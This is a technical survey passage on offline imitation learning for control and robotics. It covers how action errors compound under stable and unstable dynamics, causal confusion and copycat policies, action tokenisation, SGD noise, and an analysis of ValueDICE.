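Control theorists write $x$ for the state, $u$ for the action and $f$ for the dynamics, so that $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It requires constants $c\ge 1$ and $\lambda<1$ such that any two runs, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$, satisfy

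$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\;\le\; c\,\lambda^{t}\,\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}c\,\lambda^{t-k}\,\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert .$$

The first term bounds the remaining effect of a difference in starting states, and the sum bounds the remaining effects of differences in actions. With $c=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, an action error of 0.1 moves the next state by at most 0.1 and contributes at most 0.035 to the deviation ten steps after that. Closed-loop stability requires the same inequality to hold for the system $f(x,\pi(x)+u)$, where $u$ is now a disturbance added to the policy's action.

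An open-loop stable system can still become unstable under a policy that resembles a good one. For example, suppose that in the one-dimensional system $x'=0.9x+u$, where $x'$ is the next state, the expert applies $u=-0.4x$ and the learner $u=+0.2x$.

| Who acts | Action | Next state | A deviation of 0.01 after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0$ | $0.9x$ | 0.00005 |
| Expert | $-0.4x$ | $0.5x$ | practically zero |
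| Learner | $+0.2x$ | $1.1x$ | 1.17 |

Near $x=0$ the two policies barely differ. At $x=0.01$ their actions are 0.006 apart, and over a full expert run from that state the differences add up to only 0.012, because the expert's states shrink quickly. The learner would therefore look excellent in a test on the expert's recordings. But when it controls the system, it multiplies every deviation by 1.1 per step and does much worse than a policy that does nothing.

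Errors don't grow exponentially if the learner is itself closed-loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if such a learner's actions change at most $L$ times as fast as the state, its loss is at most $c(2+L)/(1-\lambda)$ times its summed action error, where $c$ and $\lambda$ describe the loop with the learner in control. For a learner with the expert's slope of $-0.4$, that factor is 4.8 at any horizon. But an offline learner doesn't know $f$, so it can't directly check whether its own loop is stable.

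The illustration also doesn't show that the problem is unavoidable, because any recorded state other than zero would reveal the expert's slope, and a sensible learner would then not choose $+0.2$. The problem is unavoidable only if the recordings contain no information about the direction in which errors grow.

### Two systems that produce the same recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues build such a case from two systems with two-dimensional states, $x_{t+1}=A_ix_t+u_t$, each with its own expert $u_t=K_ix_t$. With their free parameter set to 1/4, the matrices are

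$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}1.25&0.375\\-0.375&0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad K_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1.25&-0.375\\0.375&0\end{bmatrix},$$

$$A_2=\begin{bmatrix}-0.9375&0.375\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.9375&-0.375\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both systems are open-loop stable. The sum $A_i + K_i$ is the same for both, so in either system the expert sets the first coordinate to zero in a single step and halves the second. If the first coordinate starts at zero, it stays there, and the two systems produce identical recordings.

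The recordings show how the learner should respond to the second coordinate, since both experts subtract 0.375 times its value from the first, but they don't show how it should respond to the first coordinate. If the learner adds $a$ times the first coordinate to that coordinate, each step multiplies a deviation in it by $1.25+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.9375$ in the second. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if $a$ lies between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$, and in the second only if $a$ lies between $-0.0625$ and $1.9375$, so no value of $a$ shrinks it in both. The best compromise, about $-0.16$, makes deviations grow by about 9% per step in both systems, or about 88-fold over 50 steps.

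Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not reproduce the recorded actions. The first system is stable only because its second coordinate pushes back on its first coordinate. The expert cancels this push and supplies its own correction. The learner copies the cancellation from the recordings, but the correction never appears in them.

A learner can copy a linear expert exactly along the recorded line, so something else has to cause the first deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of the state space, where half of the runs start. There the expert follows a complicated smooth function, which $n$ recordings determine only up to an error of order $\epsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to the function and $s$ measures its smoothness. The correct action takes the system to the origin in one step. A slightly wrong action leaves a small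 deviation in the first coordinate, a direction the recordings don't cover.

### The lower bound and what it covers

The resulting theorem applies to policies that meet three conditions. The action depends only on the current state, not on the history or the time step. The average action is a smooth function of the state, with slope at most $L$ and curvature at most $M$. Any noise added to the average action has the same distribution in every state. A smooth network trained with squared error meets these conditions, and so does a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread.

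For the constructed family of problems, some algorithm achieves an error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states. But for every algorithm that returns a policy of the restricted kind, at least one problem in the family has

$$\text{expected extra cost}\;\ge\; C_2\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\},$$

where $C_2$ does not depend on $H$ or $n$. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 131 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200. The growth does not come from a few freak runs, since a companion theorem shows that it happens with a probability that stays above a fixed level.

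The second term in the minimum caps the guaranteed growth at $1/(ML^2)$. This cap doesn't increase with the horizon, whereas the total cost of a run can be as high as $H$. The theorem therefore proves that a tiny error can become a substantial one, but not that the policy loses nearly everything. It is also a worst-case result, so a learner may do better in the system it actually faces.

Recoverability doesn't prevent this growth. The expert in this construction could remove any deviation in the first coordinate in one step. A learner able to query the expert would soon see the right correction, but an offline learner never sees it.

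### Consequences for regularisation

The theorem places no restriction on how the algorithm uses the recordings. It covers BC, methods that infer a reward without further interaction, and offline reinforcement learning, even when the learner knows the cost function. It therefore covers any penalty the learner can compute from the expert's data alone, as long as the resulting policy stays in the restricted class.

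In the two-system example, a penalty on large weights would pull $a$ towards zero. At $a=0$, deviations grow by 25% per step in the first system but shrink by about 6% per step in the second. A penalty that makes the policy smoother lowers $L$ and $M$, which raises the level at which the guaranteed growth stops.

Such penalties can still help in a particular task, either by reducing the initial error $\epsilon_n$ or by favouring policies that happen to suit the system. In the one-dimensional illustration, any slope between $-1.9$ and $0.1$ gives a stable loop, so a penalty favouring small slopes would have avoided the failure. This works because of a fact about the dynamics that the expert's recordings need not contain.

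If the dynamics are known, restricting the learner to policies that stabilise them removes the difficulty in principle, though this may take a lot of computation. Recordings of weaker policies could also help if they contain deviations in the direction missing from the expert demonstrations, because the two systems respond differently to those deviations.

The remaining option is to leave the restricted class. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system that multiplies the state by either $+r$ or $-r$ and adds the action. The learner knows $r$, which is above one, but not the sign. Any smooth deterministic policy fails for one of the signs, but several other strategies work:

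- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the system's first response and then cancel the deviation exactly.
- A policy with a clock can try the two possible corrections in turn, and one of them brings the state to zero by the third step.
- A policy that picks one of the two corrections at random has an even chance of reaching zero at each step, and it stays there afterwards.
- A deterministic policy can switch between the corrections according to the size of the deviation, but the switches must become ever more frequent near zero, so the policy is not smooth.

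With $r=1.2$, the random strategy leaves only about one run in a thousand away from zero after ten corrections, but in that run the deviation has grown more than 6,000-fold. A further theorem suggests that this kind of trade-off is hard to avoid. It covers policies with smooth averages and much more general randomness, including most mixtures of several actions, and it measures loss in a way that gives extra weight to rare bad runs. This loss either grows exponentially with the horizon or shrinks more slowly than the error on the expert's states as recordings are added.

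### Unstable dynamics

If the system is not open-loop stable, none of these strategies is enough in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the expert keeps the system stable, but every offline algorithm incurs an extra cost of at least order $\min\{2^H\epsilon_n,1\}$ on some problem in the family. This bound holds even for policies with memory, arbitrary randomness and sudden jumps.

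The proof needs a state with enough dimensions, because in low dimensions a learner can hedge between the possibilities. The theorem covers horizons up to $\tfrac12e^{d/8}$ for a state with $d$ dimensions, so it applies to a task of 100 steps only if the state has at least 43 dimensions. It therefore doesn't rule out offline imitation of an expert balancing a single pole, a task with only a few state variables.

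*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) finds the same pattern in a physical model, where a policy controls a cloud of charged particles through an electric field. BC errors can grow exponentially along unstable directions. If the imitation loss is low on the learner's own trajectories, errors grow only polynomially in time, but an offline learner cannot measure that loss.

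### When the expert's data are spread out

The constructions all rely on an expert that never shows what to do just beside its usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a positive result for experts whose states are spread out in every direction. At each step after the first, the state must have a probability density that changes gradually over some region, and the expert must rarely come near the edge of that region. If the expert is closed-loop stable and both policies are smooth and deterministic, ordinary BC then has a loss of at most order

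$$H\,\frac{c^2}{(1-\lambda)^2}\,\big(\text{error on the expert's states}+\sqrt{\eta}\big),$$

times factors for the dimension and smoothness, where $\eta$ is the probability of being near the edge. The error on the expert's states has to be small to begin with, but the system need not be open-loop stable.

The proof uses a bound on the average error to bound the error near typical states. If two smooth policies agree on average over a region of states with some thickness, they must also have similar slopes there, so they agree a short distance from a typical state. If the learner's action error is below $(1-\lambda)r/c$ everywhere in a tube of radius $r$ around the expert's path, the expert's stabilising influence keeps the learner inside the tube.

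In the one-dimensional illustration, the expert's loop has $c=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so the error must stay below $0.5r$. The learner's error at distance $r$ from zero is $0.6r$, which is slightly too large. Recordings spread around zero would have shown that the learner's slope was wrong. One way to obtain such recordings is to add noise to the expert's actions while recording.

### Squared loss and diffusion policies in simulation

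Simchowitz and colleagues tested several learners on a four-dimensional version of their stable construction that is slightly less prone to error growth than the one in the proof. They trained on 8,192 recordings with five training seeds, and for each seed ran the policies from 16 starting states for up to 32 steps.

With BC trained on squared loss, errors compounded strongly. During training, its error on held-out expert data fell while its control cost rose, so validation loss would have been a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. Purely random actions had larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random actions eventually outperformed every learned policy. There were too many recordings for a small dataset to explain the failure, and more recordings of the same kind would not have supplied the missing direction.

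Diffusion policies did better than squared-loss BC. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in several denoising steps, guided by the state. Its randomness can differ from state to state, so it falls outside the restricted class. Executing several predicted actions in a row (action chunking) improved the results further.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that diffusion policies succeed in robotics because of this randomness. It compares regression with flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies, on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Flow had a clear advantage only on a few tasks that demand high precision, such as inserting a part. On one set of human demonstrations, flow succeeded in 78% of attempts and regression in 58%. When a deterministic policy supplied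 the demonstrations, the figures were 72% and 64%.

Removing the random starting noise at inference hardly changed success rates. A two-step policy with deterministic output, trained with noise in its second step, performed about as well as flow policies. All three policy types had the same validation loss, but they differed in how plausible their actions remained in unfamiliar states, and regression policies reacted more strongly to small changes in state. These findings fit the idea that behaviour just off the expert's path determines success, but they suggest that training noise and repeated refinement matter more than random actions.

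### Turning actions into tokens

Many recent robot models avoid continuous outputs. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions as input, often output actions as tokens from a finite list, as a language model does with words. A quantiser replaces each recorded action with a representative one. The simplest kind divides the range of each action variable into equal bins. With 256 bins for a steering command between $-1$ and 1, the representative is at most 0.004 away from the original.

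Cao and Xie show that quantising the actions lets a policy give the expert's token a positive probability, so exact agreement is possible again and the guarantees for the logarithmic loss are restored. For a deterministic expert, the part of the gap due to limited data is of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$, as in Foster and colleagues' theorem. However, quantisation also adds a rounding error $\epsilon_q$ to every action, which more data cannot remove.

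Whether the rounding matters depends on the system's stability. Suppose the learner always picks the expert's token, and each executed action is off by 0.004. In a system that shrinks deviations by a factor of 0.9 per step, the state is never more than 0.04 away from the expert's. In a system that multiplies deviations by 1.1 per step, the deviation can exceed 4 after 50 steps.

Even in a stable system the policy must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense, choosing the same token with high probability in two nearby states. For a stochastic expert whose quantised policy meets this condition, the gap is of order

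$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+H^2\epsilon_q .$$

A deterministic policy cannot meet this condition at the border between two bins, where a tiny change in the state switches the token. Cao and Xie therefore use a weaker condition that ignores small jumps. Equal bins satisfy the weaker condition when the expert's own policy changes slowly enough, because neighbouring tokens stand for similar actions. The quadratic term then disappears.

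Learned quantisers, which fit their list of representative actions to the data, can violate even the weaker condition. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert where a learned quantiser has an average error of only order $\epsilon_q$ on the expert's data. The quantised expert still loses a constant share of the maximum reward, even with unlimited recordings. A low reconstruction error on the recordings is therefore not enough to trust a quantiser.

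One of their results is compatible with the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, though it appears to contradict it. In a stable system, a policy that is smooth in the probabilistic sense, such as a Gaussian policy with fixed spread $\sigma$, has a gap of at most order $H$ times its summed action error. Against a deterministic expert, however, the Gaussian policy's noise adds an action error of order $\sigma$ at every step, while the hidden constant in the bound grows as $1/\sigma$. These two factors cancel, so the bound stays uninformative however small the noise is.

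Cao and Xie also propose a method that doesn't require smoothness. It learns a model of the dynamics, runs the policy inside the model from the real starting state, and then executes the resulting actions without using the real states that follow. This reduces the rounding term from $H^2\epsilon_q$ to $H\epsilon_q$, which they prove is the best possible order for a broad class of offline algorithms. The method depends entirely on open-loop stability and on the model staying accurate for the whole run.

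### Measuring stability in robot tasks

There is good reason to expect many robot tasks to be open-loop stable. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that policies for robot arms often output target positions, which a fast low-level controller then tracks. The policy therefore acts on the arm and controller together, and these form a stable system.

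In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added an error of typical size to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and tracked the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. A state counted as stable if a statistically clear fitted trend showed the distance at least halving over 24 steps, and as unstable if such a trend showed it at least doubling. Of the states taken from the demonstrations, at most 5.5% were stable in any task, while 3% to 31% were unstable, depending on the task. The rest showed no clear change of that size.

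Over eight steps, the unstable share rose to between 40% and 85%. Errors tended to grow quickly at first and then level off, so a short measurement overstates long-run growth. Letting the policy react to the disturbance often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the error shrink.

These measurements rarely show either theoretical extreme, whether the uniform decay that the stable case assumes or growth that continues at its initial rate. However, each test followed a single disturbance, whereas a learned policy makes a new error at every step.

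## What a policy can learn wrongly from few recordings

The stability of a system determines how far an action error spreads, but the first error often comes from the rule that the learner infers from the recordings. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. A policy that infers the cup's position from the bowl's reproduces every recorded grasp but fails when someone moves the bowl. A policy that locates the cup directly has the same training loss, so which rule the network learns depends on which it fits more easily.

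### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A camera inside a car films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the driver's actions well, because drivers brake for many steps in a row and the light is on for nearly all of them. The rule fails when the policy drives, because the light comes on only after the policy has braked. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well. Treating an effect or correlate of the expert's action as its cause is known as causal confusion.

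De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each task, they added the previous action to the input, as an extra number in the control tasks and as a symbol on the screen in the games. In the other version, they replaced the number with random noise and left the screen unchanged. Policies trained on either version made almost no error on held-out expert data. Those trained without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the validation loss and the reward.

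They also reproduce a driving result from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

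De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. During training, a random mask hides some of the inputs, and the network receives the mask and the remaining inputs. With $n$ inputs, one network contains $2^n$ policies, each relying on a different subset. The learner then finds the right subset by either running some of these policies and comparing their total rewards, or asking the expert about states where the policies disagree. In the two control tasks, tens of trial runs closed most of the gap that the extra input had caused.

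An offline learner can carry out only the first stage, because the masks supply candidate rules but the evidence for choosing among them came from outside the recordings. If the learner then uses the network with every input visible, the method reduces to dropout, a common regulariser that hides random inputs during training. Dropout helped in both control tasks, though much less than the full method, and in only one of the three Atari games.

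### Repeating the previous action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the most common form of causal confusion, which they call the copycat problem, where a policy learns to repeat the previous action. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 50 steps and then accelerates for 50. Repeating the previous action is wrong at only one of these 100 steps, but a car that follows this rule keeps braking and never leaves the junction. A policy that watches the light but misreads 5% of the frames gets through, even though its error rate is five times as high.

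Copying the expert's previous action can be distinguished from responding to the current observation only at steps where the expert changes action, and a drive of 1,000 steps may contain ten of them. A large network can memorise those ten and copy everywhere else. More recordings contain more of these steps, but in the same proportion, so copying stays just as accurate on average. The extra data helps only if training continues until it removes the last 1% of error.

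The problem arises only when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the input reveals the previous action. Two successive frames are often enough to reveal it. Wen and colleagues hid the velocities in six MuJoCo tasks, so the policy needed two frames to infer the robot's motion. They measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. The cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's in every task, and in Hopper the prediction error was eight times lower. With some HalfCheetah policies, the robot never started to move.

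Their fix splits the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into an action. A third network $D$, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, and the encoder learns to prevent this:

$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_{e_t},a_t),a_{t-1}\big).$$

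Here $\ell$ is the prediction error, $p_E$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_{e_t}$ from which the encoder draws the features, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties. The adversary also receives the current action $a_t$ as input, so the encoder is not rewarded for discarding information the two actions share, which the decoder needs. The middle term is an information bottleneck, which penalises the information passed from the encoder to the decoder.

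| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, dropout on the older one | Two frames, adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

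The second frame helped in five of the six tasks even without the fix, so the problem was that the policy gained too little from it. The fix closed 83% of the remaining gap to the expert in HalfCheetah but only 2% in Humanoid. In Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward even though it raised the prediction error on held-out data about tenfold, so that error is a poor guide to tuning this penalty. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the inputs were images.

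### Wrong causes or too little data

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner could see every variable that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden common cause. BC would find the right rule if it had unlimited recordings covering every combination of inputs and a policy class that contains the expert. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to a shortage of data or too narrow a policy class. A learner that cannot avoid all errors makes them in states with few recorded examples, such as a stationary car under a green light, and once it errs there, it stays in that state.

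They distinguish three regimes, all assuming unlimited data. In the table, $\epsilon$ is the error rate that remains on the expert's states, $\mu$ is the recoverability parameter, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the learner's frequency of visiting any state exceeds the expert's.

| Regime | Policy class contains the expert | Expert visits every state the learner reaches | Bound on BC's gap |
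|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | Zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | $\min(C\mu\epsilon H,\;\epsilon H^2)$ |
| Hard | No | No | $\epsilon H^2$ |

In both the Goldilocks and the Hard regime, the policy class cannot represent the expert, so more recordings cannot bring $\epsilon$ to zero. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $H=100$, $\mu=5$ and $C=4$, the Goldilocks bound is 20 points, while the Hard bound is 100, the whole reward. If $C$ rises to 20, the two bounds are equal.

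For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose weighting each recorded state by how much more often the learner visits it than the expert does. This makes the policy accurate in the states it will visit, and removes the factor $C$ if the weights are right. But estimating the weights requires running the policy in a simulator.

As evidence that common benchmarks are easy, they report that BC with 25 trajectories scored 5,349 in Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and 3,258 in Hopper against 3,554. These scores support their view of the benchmarks, but 25 trajectories is a lot, and a policy trained on only two can still do badly at a task in the Easy regime. Both camps agree that if the expert reacts to something the learner never observes, such as a siren outside the camera's view, the failure persists however many recordings there are.

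### History in current robot policies

The older experiments used networks that predict a single action by regression. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the copycat measurement on both regression and diffusion policies. Regression policies were again more predictable from their own past actions than the expert was. Diffusion policies with 16 steps of history had the opposite fault, as the link between their successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Yet these policies also got worse with a long history, so copying cannot be the only reason history does harm.

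Their regulariser therefore does the opposite of Wen and colleagues' adversary. Past-token prediction trains the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones, which forces it to keep that information. On average, the complete method about tripled the success rate of long-history diffusion policies. One kind of policy benefits from a penalty that removes past actions and another from one that preserves them, so it makes sense to measure predictability before choosing either.

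Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, 2026) trained nearly 200 policies and found history less harmful than earlier work had suggested. They used half, one and two times the usual number of demonstrations for each task. With half the usual number, longer histories reduced success at pushing a T-shaped block and at fitting a square nut on a peg. This drop shrank as data increased, and for the nut it was no longer statistically significant at twice the usual number. Longer histories did not reduce success at lifting a cube with any amount of data tested.

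In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, the robot must remember where a block started. It pushes the block to the centre, moves away, and then pushes it back to the side it came from. With half the usual data, long-history policies still did worse than short-history ones. When the long-history policies managed both pushes, they usually chose the correct side, so the problem was learning to push rather than remembering the side. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that these policies overfit, which then leads them into unfamiliar states. To address this, they train one policy on a mixture of short and long histories. With little data, this policy was 1.25 to 2 times as successful as the best ordinary long-history policy, depending on the task.

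They also attribute part of Torne and colleagues' gain to freezing the image encoder, a separate step in the method, and found that the network architecture used there performs poorly with long histories in any case. *BPP* (2026) likewise reports that past-token prediction works only under certain task conditions, and that long histories can contain other irrelevant patterns over time even where no past actions are visible. Researchers have not yet settled how far causal confusion in the strict sense affects diffusion policies.

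More data helps only if it breaks the misleading correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines large collections pooled from many smaller datasets, and traces shortcuts to low variety within each dataset and large differences between them. If one laboratory films one task from one angle, the angle predicts the task, and a thousand more recordings from the same laboratory won't change that. Some image regularisers try to break such correlations without new recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) describes one called OREO, which hides all the pixels of randomly chosen objects during training. GABRIL's own method adds a penalty based on where a person was looking, and combining the two worked better than OREO alone. The gaze data is extra information from the human, much like the expert's answers in de Haan and colleagues' method.

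A network can learn the wrong thing when one of its inputs is part of its target. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, late 2026) adds a small correction network to a large frozen robot policy and trains it on moments when a human operator takes over. The network's target is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the network also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and it then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding this version of the correction network lowered the success rate to 40.0%, while a version that received only the size of the planned movement raised it to 95.0%.

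Guo and colleagues prove that the first version is equivalent to ordinary BC of the operator, and argue that no amount of data removes the shortcut. The equivalence holds for any dataset, but BC of the operator could itself succeed with enough takeovers and a large enough network, so the poor performance need not last. The result shows that removing one input can matter a great deal when the corrections are few.

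### Noise from the training procedure

Even with the right inputs and plenty of data, two nearly identical sets of weights can behave very differently. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, so every step is noisy. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a Walker2d policy after every update over part of its training. Reward jumped by more than half its maximum, while the BC loss moved by less than 1% of its range. The swings persisted when the learner received fresh expert recordings at every step, so more data would not have removed them.

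Block and colleagues explain the effect with a reward that drops abruptly. Suppose a weight's best value is zero, the loss is half the weight's square, and the robot falls if the weight is more than 0.1 from zero. With a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance one, SGD leaves the weight outside this range about two thirds of the time, though the average loss is only 0.026 above its minimum.

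Averaging the weights removes most of this noise. An exponential moving average keeps a second copy of the weights,

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

and uses that copy to act. With $\gamma=0.001$, the averaged weight in the example is beyond the cliff less than once in 100,000 steps. Larger batches and a faster decay of the step size also calmed the swings in Walker2d, at a cost in computation or training speed. Dropout and stronger weight decay did not, and often made them worse.

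The benefit depends on the number of recordings. The next table shows Walker2d rewards over the middle half of training, as a share of the expert's. The swing is the difference between the best and worst checkpoints in that period.

| Recordings | Mean reward | Mean reward with averaging | Swing | Swing with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
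| 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 900 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

These runs gradually reduced the step size to zero, and with 900 recordings that alone brought the final policy to the expert's level. Averaging matters more when the step size stays constant. With 200 recordings, it raised the final reward from 0.60 to 0.85. The swings also vary between tasks and were mild in Ant and Humanoid.

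With ten recordings, every checkpoint was poor, so there was almost nothing to smooth out, and both versions finished at 0.32 of the expert's reward. Li and colleagues came close to the expert on MuJoCo tasks with a single complete trajectory, so the number of recordings probably doesn't fully explain such a low score. Such experiments also differ in the expert, the network and the strength of the weight penalty.

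## Penalties that use the expert's recordings alone

When a dataset is small, many policies fit it equally well, and a penalty makes the learner favour some over others. The simplest penalties act on the network's weights. Others push the policy to match the expert's occupancy distribution, and the ValueDICE algorithm at first appeared to achieve this offline from a single demonstration. Li and colleagues were trying to explain that success when they obtained near-expert results with behaviour cloning (BC).

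### How ValueDICE rewrites occupancy matching

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the occupancy distributions of the policy and the expert,

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\Vert d^E)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\log\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^E(s,a)}\Big].$$

If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are equal and there is no imitation gap. But the formula averages over $d^\pi$, which an offline learner can't sample from. ValueDICE removes this average in two steps.

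The first step is an identity known as the Donsker–Varadhan representation:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\Vert d^E)=\min_x\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

Here $x$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. The minimum is at $x=\log(d^\pi/d^E)$, up to a constant. If the policy spends 30% of its time on a pair where the expert spends 10%, the best $x$ for that pair is $\log 3$, about 1.1.

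The second term still needs samples from $d^\pi$, so the second step replaces $x$ with a difference between successive values of another function $\nu$:

$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. Along a run of the policy, every value of $\nu$ after the first now appears twice with opposite signs, and the sum collapses:

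$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\nu(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

Only the starting states remain, and the demonstrations contain examples of those. The full objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

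At the optimum, $\nu(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of the log ratios $\log(d^\pi/d^E)$ from the state-action pair $(s,a)$ onwards. The policy learns to choose actions with a low $\nu$, which lead to pairs that the expert visits more often than the policy does.

The rewriting is exact for the true averages, but a few recordings give only a rough estimate of the average over $d^E$. The online version of ValueDICE therefore mixes in transitions from the policy's own past runs, with a weight of 0.1. In one of the paper's examples, the states form a ring and the demonstrations cover only three of them, yet ValueDICE learns to return to the expert's states from all the others. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations where actions lead in those other states, so it must get those transitions from another source. In the offline setting, the weight on past runs is zero, but ValueDICE still outperformed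 BC on MuJoCo tasks with a single trajectory.

### What remains of the objective offline

In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li and colleagues asked where this advantage came from, given that no offline method can do much better than BC in the worst case. ValueDICE treats every recorded state as a possible starting state. For one recorded run of $T$ steps, its offline objective is then

$$\log\frac1T\sum_{t}e^{\nu(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})}[\nu(s_{t+1},a)]}-\frac{1-\gamma}{T}\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\nu(s_t,a)\big].$$

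This formula depends on the policy only through its actions in recorded states. In a task with finitely many states, the policy's behaviour in unrecorded states therefore has no effect on the objective.

Li and colleagues support this reading with two theorems, both for finite state and action spaces. The first sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. The objective then compares the recorded state-action pairs with recorded states paired with the policy's actions. The two sets match if the policy copies the expert, so BC's solution is one of the optimal ones. ValueDICE normally uses $\gamma=0.99$, which the theorem doesn't cover. But in the experiments, the version with $\gamma=0$, which ignores how one step leads to the next, could also outperform BC trained without a penalty. The advantage therefore can't depend on matching occupancies over time.

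The second theorem covers a different way of matching distributions, for one demonstration by a deterministic expert. It minimises the sum of absolute differences

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big|d^\pi_h(s,a)-\hat d^E_h(s,a)\big|,$$

where $\hat d^E_h$ puts all its weight on the pair recorded at step $h$. The policy has to act at random in unrecorded states. Under these conditions, the theorem states that BC is the only best policy. The loss at each step is twice the probability that the policy is not at the recorded pair, so copying the recorded action brings an immediate gain.

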